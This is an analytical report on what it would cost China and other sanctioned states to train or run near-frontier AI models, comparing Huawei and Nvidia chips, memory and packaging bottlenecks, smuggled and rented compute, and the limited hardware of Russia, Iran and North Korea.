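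Electricity costs much less than its prominence in the debate suggests. Nvidia's chief executive has argued that China's abundant green energy would let its AI companies get by with a larger number of inefficient chips, according to Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China*. Huawei's systems do use more power than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's GB200 rack. The same article puts the price of electricity in some regions of China at $56 per megawatt-hour.

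At the CloudMatrix's rate of 1.46 kilowatts per chip, 50,000 Ascends would draw 73 megawatts, or about 95 with cooling and electrical losses. Over 49 days they would use 112,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost $6.3 million. The 6,250 Nvidia chips would use about $1.1 million of electricity at the same price. This difference of about $5 million is tiny compared with the $1.6 billion difference in chip costs. The electricity gap may also be smaller than estimated, because the CloudMatrix figure is for the older 910C. The market research company TrendForce reports that a card built on the 950PR, the 950DT's sister chip, uses 600 watts.

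If electricity for Huawei's cluster cost twice the Chinese price, the whole programme would cost about 1 percent more, so cheap power does little to make up for expensive chips.

### What if the cluster runs worse than expected?

Utilisation and availability matter far more than the price of power, and they are the least certain numbers in the calculation. This table shows how many days a K3-size run would take on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs.

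| | 40% availability | 60% availability | 75% availability | 90% availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% utilisation | 139 | 93 | 74 | 62 |
| 30% utilisation | 93 | 62 | 49 | 41 |
| 40% utilisation | 69 | 46 | 37 | 31 |

The time falls by a factor of 4.5 from the worst case to the best. To finish in 49 days, the government would need 141,000 chips ($5.2 billion) in the worst case and 31,000 ($1.2 billion) in the best. At 75 percent availability, engineers who raised utilisation from 20 to 30 percent would save about $900 million in chips. This is a strong reason to spend generously on software and staff. It is also a reason to doubt that a government could match these figures by buying the hardware and giving it to an inexperienced ministry.

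The formula treats availability as independent of the number of chips, so it overstates how well the largest clusters would perform. In the previous section's example, each chip interrupts the run for ten minutes once every 1,000 days. At that rate, the 286,000 Ascends needed for a Grok 4-size run would cause 286 interruptions a day. These would total more than 24 hours, so the run would make almost no progress.

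If the operators cut failures by 70 percent, the cluster would work about 40 percent of the time, and the run would take 11 months instead of the six in the first table. Real clusters can avoid some of this delay by replacing faulty machines without stopping the rest, but nobody has publicly shown that this works on hundreds of thousands of Huawei chips. The $10.6 billion for that run is therefore better read as a minimum.

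### Why published penalties differ

Estimates of the penalty for using inferior chips range from almost nothing to sixfold or more, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI divides rated speed by price. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per second for $40,000, and Huawei's 950DT performs 2 × 10^15 for an assumed $20,000, so the B300 offers 3.4 times as much speed per dollar. At Huawei's new price, it offers 6.3 times as much. Both figures leave out utilisation and availability. They also compare the chips at 4-bit precision, where Nvidia's lead is largest, though few developers yet use it for training.

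The comparison is very different for memory bandwidth. At Epoch AI's prices, both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes per second per dollar, so on paper a buyer who mainly wants inference loses nothing by choosing Huawei. Now that the 950DT's price has risen, a B300 bought from Nvidia at $40,000 provides almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar. In China, where a smuggled B300 costs $375,000, the 950DT provides five times as much bandwidth per dollar.

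IFP's premiums of about 20 percent for the B30A and 50 percent for the H200 are lower because they compare Nvidia's products with one another. The B30A was a proposed chip for China with half the components of a B300 at a little under half the price. IFP estimates that a B30A cluster as powerful as a B300 cluster would cost 10 percent more for servers, twice as much for the network and 20 percent less for energy. Servers, network and energy make up 71, 19 and 10 percent of the cluster's cost, so the total is 24 percent higher, mostly because twice as many chips have to be connected.

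IFP's analysis of the H200 gives a similar result, using cloud rental prices as a guide to server costs. An H200 server performs 16 × 10^15 8-bit FLOP per second and rents for $22.58 an hour, while a B300 server performs 36 × 10^15 and rents for $41.24. Matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers, which rent for $50.81, only 23 percent more. But they also need 2.25 times as much network equipment and about 50 percent more power, which brings the weighted increase in total cost to roughly 45 percent, rounded by IFP to about 50.

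The estimate predates the 25 percent US tariff on H200 sales. If Nvidia passed the tariff on in full, the premium would rise to around 60 percent. The premium would be much higher if American labs learned to train with 4-bit numbers, which H200s do not support. IFP estimates that an H200 cluster would then deliver only a fifth as much training per dollar as a B300 cluster.

Even so, licensed H200s would be a bargain for a Chinese buyer at present prices. At 40 percent utilisation and 90 percent availability, about 15,800 of them would finish a K3-size run in 49 days. IFP reports 2025 prices of $400,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, so the servers for this run would cost around $0.9 billion, or $1.1 billion with the tariff. That is about half the price of equivalent servers with 950DTs or smuggled B300s. US decisions on H200 licences could therefore affect Chinese buyers' training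 costs more than any plausible change in Chinese electricity prices.

### Why a training run can sound so cheap

Press reports often give much smaller sums for training a model, the best-known being about $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3. In testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen explained that this figure came from multiplying 2,788,000 hours of chip time by an estimated $2 an hour. That is the rental value of the final run. To do the same work in two months, DeepSeek would have needed about 1,900 chips. At $35,000 each, the price of an H100 with its share of a server in the smuggling case described earlier, they would have cost $68 million to buy.

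The K3-size run looks just as cheap if it is charged only for the chip time it uses. On GB300s it takes 7.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $53 million at the American rental rate of $7.19 an hour that Freedom Bunker quotes. On 950DTs, the run's share of the cards' purchase price is $63 million if each card lasts four years. A government can pay these sums only if it can rent somebody else's cluster or already has one with plenty of other work to do.

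In early 2026 a Chinese state project could have rented servers within China. The Standard reports rates of up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server on a one-year contract. At that rate, renting 781 servers for a year would have cost about $255 million, a third of their black-market price at the time. By the end of the year, a reseller in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that such servers had long been unavailable to rent or buy.

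### Could a government afford it?

Cunningham estimates that a K3-scale programme on mostly domestic hardware would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. On the assumptions above, that would cost roughly $4 billion to $8 billion, or about 1.6 to 3.2 percent of China's official 2025 defence budget of about $250 billion. The government would still own the chips afterwards.

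Chinese companies already plan purchases of this size. ByteDance intended to spend more than $5.6 billion on Ascend chips in 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei’s Ascend AI* (2025). DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026)). Those chips would cost about $6 billion at the September price. DeepSeek wants them mainly for inference. If it used them all for training, at the same efficiency as before, it could finish a K3-size run in 15 days and a Grok 4-size run in just under 11 months.

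The chip controls also seem to cost such a programme much more than they cost to enforce. The Ascend programme costs about $3.2 billion more than the lawful Nvidia one. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for $223 million for fiscal year 2025, according to IAPS.

Servers, network and buildings for the 286,000 950DTs in a Grok 4-size programme would cost about $21 billion, compared with $3 billion for the equivalent Nvidia cluster. If the final run of 180 days used a fifth of the programme's chip time, the programme would take two and a half years. The $21 billion is about 8 percent of China's official annual defence budget. China could afford that if it considered the model important enough, and could build the cluster if Huawei could supply the chips. Few of the other governments under these controls could do the same. Even the smaller programme would cost half of Iran's 2024 military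 spending, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at about $8 billion.

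## If money is not the limit, what is?

Those prices matter only if Huawei can deliver the chips. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that Chinese factories make fewer chips as well as weaker ones. It disputes the view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that China can make up for weak chips by using more of them. A government can pay double to get its chips from Huawei first, but the factories won't make more chips that year.

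Making an AI chip takes three main steps. One factory prints the processor dies, another makes the memory, and a third joins them in a package. The step with the least capacity limits how many chips can be made.

### Processor dies

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits onto a silicon wafer with light, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The Dutch company ASML does not ship China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's dies, therefore uses an older kind and exposes each fine layer several times, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

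Many of SMIC's dies also don't work. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that 26 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies were usable in September 2026, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

Huawei can improve its yield by making dies smaller, because a small die is less likely to contain a defect. Suppose 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same defect density, about 18 percent of the Ascend 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the Ascend 950 series' 400-square-millimetre dies. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard wafer would give about 19 good large dies or 62 good small ones. The small dies add up to twice as much working silicon, which is probably why Huawei accepted a newer chip that is slower than the 910C on 16-bit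 numbers.

So far, Huawei has been shorter of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than of dies. McGuire reports in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs at two dies per chip. He also cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of HBM. The chip forecast was too low. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei finished 800,000 chips that year, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports shipments of 812,000. The extra chips depended on foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in.

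### Memory

HBM is a stack of memory dies, so a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean companies started shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to an article in the Hindustan Times.

If a memory stack has eight layers and fails whenever any layer fails, a success rate of 82 percent per layer leaves about 20 percent of stacks usable. Raising the rate to 95 percent would make about two-thirds of them usable and more than triple CXMT's output from the same wafers. Real faults don't follow this simple model exactly, but manufacturing experience could apparently add as much memory as new factories.

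Meanwhile, Huawei has been using up foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks of 16 gigabytes each before the US controls on memory took effect, and assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C carries eight stacks. Epoch assumes a fifth of packages fail, so each working 910C uses up ten stacks and each of the smaller 910Bs five. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made roughly 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs from this supply, which would have taken 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch adds another 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile in 2025.

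The next table shows Epoch's estimate for 2026. The H100-equivalents in each row are calculated from the chips' rated speeds, and the total is Epoch's own figure.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
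| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese HBM. The smuggled share is especially uncertain, because Epoch inferred it from jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung products. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will have to rely on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM, or designs like the 950PR that don't use HBM.

Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's request. Prefill takes a lot of calculation for each byte the chip fetches from memory, so slow memory does little harm. Slow memory would do more harm in decoding, when the model generates its answer, so Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

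### Packaging

In the last step, the factory mounts the processor dies and memory on a slab of silicon that carries thousands of fine wires between them. A failure at this step wastes parts that already worked. At Epoch's assumed success rate of 80 percent, the factory throws away one set of dies and memory for every four chips it finishes.

China is stronger in packaging than in the other two steps. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and much of the equipment they need is free of export controls. But Huawei plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the 950, while SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain must therefore come from bigger dies or more dies per package, both of which make failures more likely. If packaging or dies run short before memory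 does, Epoch's forecasts are too high.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. It puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even with the high end of Epoch's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, the figure is only 6 percent.

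The gap would be much wider if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. Together these make a gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028, Epoch expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 and the computing-per-gigabyte ratio to rise to 9, for a gap of about 100-fold. Memory is therefore the main bottleneck until about 2028, when the weakness of Huawei's chips becomes nearly as important.

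The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts Huawei's share lower still, at 1 to 2 percent in 2026. According to Feith's essay for the Hudson Institute, IFP expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, compared with 6.89 million from the United States. IFP's share is lower than Epoch's partly because IFP counts all US production, while Epoch counts only Nvidia's. IFP also expects Huawei to produce less. At Epoch's ratio of 6.75 Ascend 950s to one B300, IFP's range equals 420,000 to 1.1 million Ascend 950s, whereas Epoch's estimate is 1.5 million chips, some of them faster 910Cs. Another IFP analysis gives a wider range for China, 1 to 4 percent of US production.

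| Forecast | Year | Main assumption | Huawei's output, H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median | 2027 | 2 million Ascend 950s | 1 million | 1% |
| McGuire, aggressive | 2027 | 4 million Ascend 950s | 2 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | Chinese HBM only | 1 million | 1% |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | Ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | 11 million | 11% |
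| Epoch AI | 2030 | China makes 18 times as much HBM as in late 2026 | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

The H100-equivalents for McGuire's forecasts are based on the rated speed of Huawei's 950 chip. His median assumptions look too low: he assumed Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026, while Epoch's later estimates are 800,000 and 1.5 million. His aggressive assumptions were right for 2025 and somewhat high for 2026, but even under those assumptions, Huawei would have only about 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

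Epoch's 2028 forecast depends on CXMT's factories. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Epoch also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It calls the smuggling scenario implausible because that much memory would cost over $40 billion. The 2030 figure is a rough calculation based on a chip with no published specifications.

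The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. China could still have a severe shortage, because domestic companies' market share rises when imports disappear, even if they make no more chips. Nvidia and AMD supplied about 2.4 million of the 4 million AI chips that China received in 2025, according to figures in Tom's Hardware, and Chinese factories would have to replace most of these to keep the total from falling.

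### What does China already have?

A government can also use chips that are already installed, which come from several sources. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the amount from each source.

| Source | Estimate, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
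| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first two rows are the most reliable because ChinaTalk could base them on company filings and published sales estimates. Huawei accounts for over three-quarters of the Chinese-designed total. H20s make up nearly half of the computing power imported lawfully. China bought about 1.5 million of them, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, though they compare more favorably at inference.

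ChinaTalk estimated the other two rows by simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of smugglers and how much each one sells, and adds up the result. It repeats this 200,000 times to show how widely the totals vary. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* started instead from the work Chinese companies need to do, and also reached 2.8 million. Its author admits to a lot of guesswork, so the match is only mildly reassuring.

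Smuggling is the better documented of the two. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways. On the export side, court cases and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Nearly 90 percent of these come from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found between 10 and 80 percent of it. The resulting median estimate was 530,000.

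On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each one handled and reached 700,000. Combining the two methods gave 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe directly.

Later evidence points to the upper half of that range. In September 2026, ETV Bharat's *How Blacklisted Chinese Firm Gained Access To America's Latest AI Chip Tech* relayed a New York Times investigation into Aivres, the Californian arm of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. The investigation found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of technology through South-East Asia, including more than $3 billion of servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Adding all of this to Epoch's total would count some chips twice, because Aivres was one of Megaspeed's suppliers.

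IFP assumes that smugglers will take 4 percent of planned US production in 2026, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). These are evidently B300-equivalents, since 4 percent of IFP's 6.89 million B300-equivalents is also 276,000. They would equal about 620,000 H100s in 8-bit computing power, which is almost as much as China smuggled in during all previous years combined, by Epoch's median estimate. But IFP did not derive the 4 percent from observed shipments.

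Estimates of how many chips China rents vary even more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents from reported deals and an upper bound of about 9 million from the computing power that American laboratories have not rented. Its author thinks the lower figure is probably closer to the truth.

China's total has grown since April. In an October 2026 study, IFP estimated it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and projected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 percent of it from US-designed chips (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post). IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and another fifth to smuggling, according to the Hindustan Times. Those shares of 4.6 million are roughly 1 million and 900,000 H100-equivalents.

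ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's computing power but a third of what its companies could use to train the most advanced models, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Rented chips sit in much larger clusters than most domestic chips do. They are also in other countries, where a Chinese ministry can't seize them, and a US rule issued that month may cut off access to many of them.

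Legal imports could change the total fastest. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the US rule of January 2026 would allow sales of about 890,000 H200-class chips, with as much rated computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing has in effect blocked these imports, though many H200s are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. A government that considered its AI project urgent could let them in.

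Chinese companies have also bought over a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. This is far more than you would expect from the procurement records and smuggling cases described earlier. If every card were an RTX 5090, a million of them would have the 16-bit computing power of about 210,000 H100s. The companies mostly use the cards for prefill and other simple work.

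### One programme's share

A programme like Kimi K3's needs 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, or 3 to 7 percent of Huawei's 2026 output. By IFP's count, 50,000 950DTs are only about half a percent of China's total computing power. Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's is therefore a poor guide to whether one government can train one model. In 2028, Huawei's output using only Chinese memory may be just 1 percent of Nvidia's, but it would be 40 times what the smaller version of this programme needs.

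The share is larger if the project can use only 950DTs. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of them in 2026, so the programme would take 16 to 31 percent. Mass production also starts only in the second half of the year, so a project that needs chips sooner could use 910Cs. Finishing a K3-size run in 49 days would take 33,000 of them, about 8 percent of that year's production.

The more plentiful 950PR might also work for pre-training. It has the same processor as the 950DT, and pre-training, like prefill, involves a lot of calculation per byte. On 16-bit numbers, the 950PR can do about 310 operations for every byte its memory delivers, compared with about 295 for the H100, which many laboratories have used for training. The ratios are close because the 950PR's processor and memory are both slower than the H100's. Nobody has publicly reported a large training run on 950PRs, and the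 H100 comparison leaves out software and the links between chips. If the 950PR did work, the shortage of HBM would limit a state's inference much more than its training.

Larger runs use up this margin quickly. Training a model the size of Grok 4 in six months would take at least 286,000 950DTs, or nearly 90 percent of the year's supply. Staying near the frontier also means buying more chips every year. If the project started with 100,000 chips and had to triple its fleet annually, it would need 900,000 in 2028, including 600,000 new ones. The new chips alone would take about 30 percent of the output Epoch forecasts from Chinese memory. With better chips, the project would need fewer of them but the same share of computing power.

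ChinaTalk argues that to match the frontier, Chinese companies would have to pool their chips more than any American laboratory does, which is difficult because they are fierce rivals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited by the Hindustan Times.

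### What would Beijing give up?

The companies that would lose chips to a state project are already short of them. The Financial Times report puts China's supply in 2026 at up to 3.5 million AI chips, about a million of them made abroad, and demand at well over 5 million. That leaves a shortfall of at least 1.5 million, which reserving 100,000 chips for the project would increase by less than 7 percent. The economy as a whole could bear that, but it might be too much for the companies that lost their chips.

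Much of the competing demand comes from inference. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting usage after an update. In November, DeepSeek imposed restrictions that gave priority to training, including a limit on the length of documents its chatbot would read. Both companies turned away some paying or potential customers, a choice that a government would face on a larger scale.

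How much service users lose depends on which chips the government takes. A K3-size run in 49 days needs either 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs or 6,250 of Nvidia's GB300s, but Cunningham estimates that each GB300 does only as much inference as about three 950DTs. Taking the GB300s would therefore remove as much inference capacity as taking about 19,000 950DTs, rather than 50,000. To disrupt the public least, a planner would requisition smuggled or stockpiled Nvidia hardware and leave Huawei's chips to serve users.

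But Chinese laboratories need that Nvidia hardware to train their own models, so the burden would shift from current users to research on future models. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has said that a lack of chips will slow the training of its Hunyuan models, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has warned that his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years. Both companies are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and both have income from other businesses.

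DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less protection. They make no profit and must keep releasing new models to raise money. An analyst at the research firm Morningstar calls stalling "an existential risk" for them. An investor in Shanghai warns that engineers may change jobs or leave China if they can't get computing power. A state project that took these laboratories' chips could drive away the engineers it needs. Beijing could avoid this by making one of the laboratories its contractor, but the others would still have fewer chips.

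## What can governments without a chip industry do?

Russia, Iran and North Korea have no domestic supply of AI chips to divert to a state project. As far as public evidence shows, none of them has imported close to enough chips for a near-frontier training run.

### Russia

Russia's supercomputers for training AI date from before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and contain older Nvidia chips, according to *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia, which is hungry for advanced US chips* (Bryanski, Reuters, November 2026). Sanctions then cut off lawful imports. Russia can't make replacements, because its most advanced chipmaking plan is for 65-nanometre production by 2030, roughly 25 years behind the leading factories (*Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, Tom's Hardware).

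Russia's flagship model, GigaChat, belongs to Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which runs it on a mixture of stockpiled Western processors, Chinese ones and some Russian hardware. In May 2026 Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said during a state visit to Beijing that he hoped to use Chinese chips, though he did not say which. Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026) noted that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order Huawei processors. Six months later, a person with knowledge of Gref's discussions told Reuters that they had been inconclusive. Huawei can't meet demand from its Chinese customers, so a Russian bank would probably need Beijing's help to get a large order filled.

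Smaller orders do get through. VTB, another large Russian bank, is testing a cluster of Chinese processors in place of Nvidia's, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. A VTB executive said the chips worked well without major changes, but that finding, testing and importing Chinese technology on an industrial scale was difficult. In October 2026, CNews, a Russian technology site, reported that a government working group had proposed allowing foreign AI processors in critical infrastructure and state systems because Russian ones were lacking. Officials would probably not propose this if they had an adequate domestic chip in reserve.

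Russian companies may also rent computing power abroad, as a new decree lets them use foreign data centres if the security services agree. President Putin signed it after Ukrainian drones targeted Russian data centres and supercomputers. Sberbank and Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, have not said whether they will move anything abroad.

Nobody has published a reliable count of Russia's AI chips, and the number smuggled in since 2022 is unknown. It is also unclear how good Russia's models are. Sberbank released GigaChat Ultra, with a new reasoning mode, in March 2026 and further versions in November. Reuters describes Russia as trailing the United States and China but gives no independent test scores to show by how much. According to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026), a new AI law puts domestic models under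 state control. The Russian government could therefore probably use whatever its companies build.

### Iran

The evidence on Iran is much thinner. *La IA iraní bajo las bombas*, an opinion article in the Miami newspaper Diario Las Américas, says the country's most powerful AI computer is Simorgh, which dates from 2021 and performs 0.56 quadrillion operations a second. If that figure is for 64-bit numbers, as is customary for supercomputers, one server with eight H100s would roughly match it. The article also says that Iranian buyers have paid up to three times the world price for Nvidia chips on grey markets, and that the large American cloud companies block Iranian customers. The article is a weak source for these numbers, and Iran may have newer hardware that it has not announced.

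Iran presented a national AI platform, developed with Sharif University of Technology, in March 2025. US and Israeli attacks later damaged it. Officials said the core software had survived and that they would restore the service using private companies' computing capacity, according to *National AI platform to be redeveloped* in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times. These are the government's own claims, and there is no reliable information on how well the platform's models perform or whether Iranian engineers trained them from scratch.

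Iran does have trained researchers, but its share of papers at international AI conferences has fallen from 1.9 percent in 2014 to about 0.5 percent since 2022, according to the same newspaper.

A government without a chip industry can also buy the results of AI. In 2024 Iran's Revolutionary Guard bought a satellite from Chang Guang, a Chinese company that had used 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train a model that analyses satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* points out that the sale does not prove that Iran also got the model. The case shows that a narrow military tool may need very little hardware.

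### North Korea

North Korean researchers name some of their hardware in journal papers. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) summarises a study of their papers from 2023 to 2026 by the Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean state think tank. The papers mention Nvidia's Tesla P100 (a data-centre chip) and RTX 2070 (a gaming card), and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820 (a phone processor). All three went on sale between 2016 and 2018. A P100 is about a fiftieth as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers.

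The institute infers that the chips arrived second-hand or through third countries, but it did not trace any shipments. It concludes that North Korea has at least the servers of an ordinary research institute and can do face recognition, speech synthesis and video tracking. Journal papers are good evidence of what the researchers used, but nobody would publish the specifications of a secret military cluster, so the papers are poor evidence of an upper limit on North Korea's hardware.

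Other observers have not found such a cluster either. The Human Rights Foundation refers to North Korea's apparent inability to get advanced AI chips. *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, a column by Kim, a professor at Seoul National University, says the country cannot develop cutting-edge models because it lacks chips, data and electricity.

In October 2026 North Korea exhibited its first public chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, at a trade show in Pyongyang. A banner called it "our style" of generative AI, a phrase that normally means a domestic product. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* reports that 38 North, a website that follows the country closely, thinks the developers most likely started with a foreign open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Broadcast coverage did not show what hardware the chatbot runs on.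 Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* adds that outsiders cannot tell whether the developers trained a model, adapted one, or only wrote instructions for an existing one.

North Korea's hackers also seem to be using downloaded models. Genians, a South Korean security company, said in August 2026 that it had found Ollama, GPT4All and Msty on infrastructure linked to the state hacking group Kimsuky (NDTV's *North Korean Hackers Develop AI Tools To Automate Cyberattacks*). These programs run downloaded models on a user's own computer. Nobody has independently verified the finding, but the group would have good reason to use local models, which let hackers analyse stolen documents without sending them to a foreign company.

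### A country that can buy the chips

Kazakhstan has no advanced chip industry either, but it is under no embargo. In October 2026 Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, said it was ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. If each server holds the usual eight, the full order would come to 2,400 chips. At 40 percent utilisation and 90 percent availability, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 54 days.

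The order is the first stage of a planned $2 billion computing centre. Euro2day's *Συνεργασία Freedom Holding και Καζακστάν για την προώθηση υποδομών ΑΙ* reports that the site has 100 megawatts of power available and that OpenAI has agreed to provide a version of ChatGPT for 165,000 Kazakh teachers. Freedom Holding has only announced the order, so the chips may arrive late or not at all. If they do arrive, one company's first purchase would give Kazakhstan more modern AI hardware than Iran and North Korea together are known to have.

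The contrast may not last if embargoed governments can rent computing power from their neighbours. Kazakhstan's president told Putin in November that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in his country, and Bryanski reports that many Russian companies already operate in Central Asia without restrictions. The US rule of November 2026 on foreign data centres covers customers from China and other restricted places, but it is not yet clear how strictly officials will apply it to Russian customers in Kazakhstan.

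### Why run a model instead of training one?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a government that wants to use one needs enough memory to hold it. Barnett puts the size of the top open-weight models at about a terabyte. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters of 4 bits each, which makes exactly one terabyte, and uses 50 billion of them for each token, and that the intermediate results for a few users need another 200 gigabytes. The table compares the number of chips needed to hold this model with the number needed to train a model with 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. It uses the same assumptions about utilisation and availability as the cost estimates above, and treats the P100 like a gaming card.

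| Hardware | Chips to hold the model | Chips for a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days | Training chips per chip needed to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 5 | 1,400 | 290 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15 | 3,600 | 240 |
| Ascend 950DT | 9 | 11,400 | 1,300 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 38 | 44,000 | 1,200 |
| Tesla P100 | 75 | 460,000 | 6,100 |

The worse a government's hardware is, the more it gains by running someone else's model instead of training its own. Old and cheap chips lag much further behind new ones in speed than in memory, and memory determines whether a model can run at all. North Korea could conceivably find the 75 P100s needed to run a model, but Nvidia may never have made the 460,000 needed to train one.

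Slow links, which severely hamper training, matter less for running a model. If each of the 38 gaming cards holds a few of the model's layers, only a small amount of data has to pass from card to card for each token. The cards also have to read 25 gigabytes of active parameters in turn for each token, at 1,792 gigabytes a second, so one user could get at most about 70 tokens a second. Delays between machines would reduce that. A good server with enough ordinary memory and no AI chips reads about 460 gigabytes a second and could produce at most 18 tokens a second. That would be too slow for a large office but might suit an analyst who leaves it running overnight.

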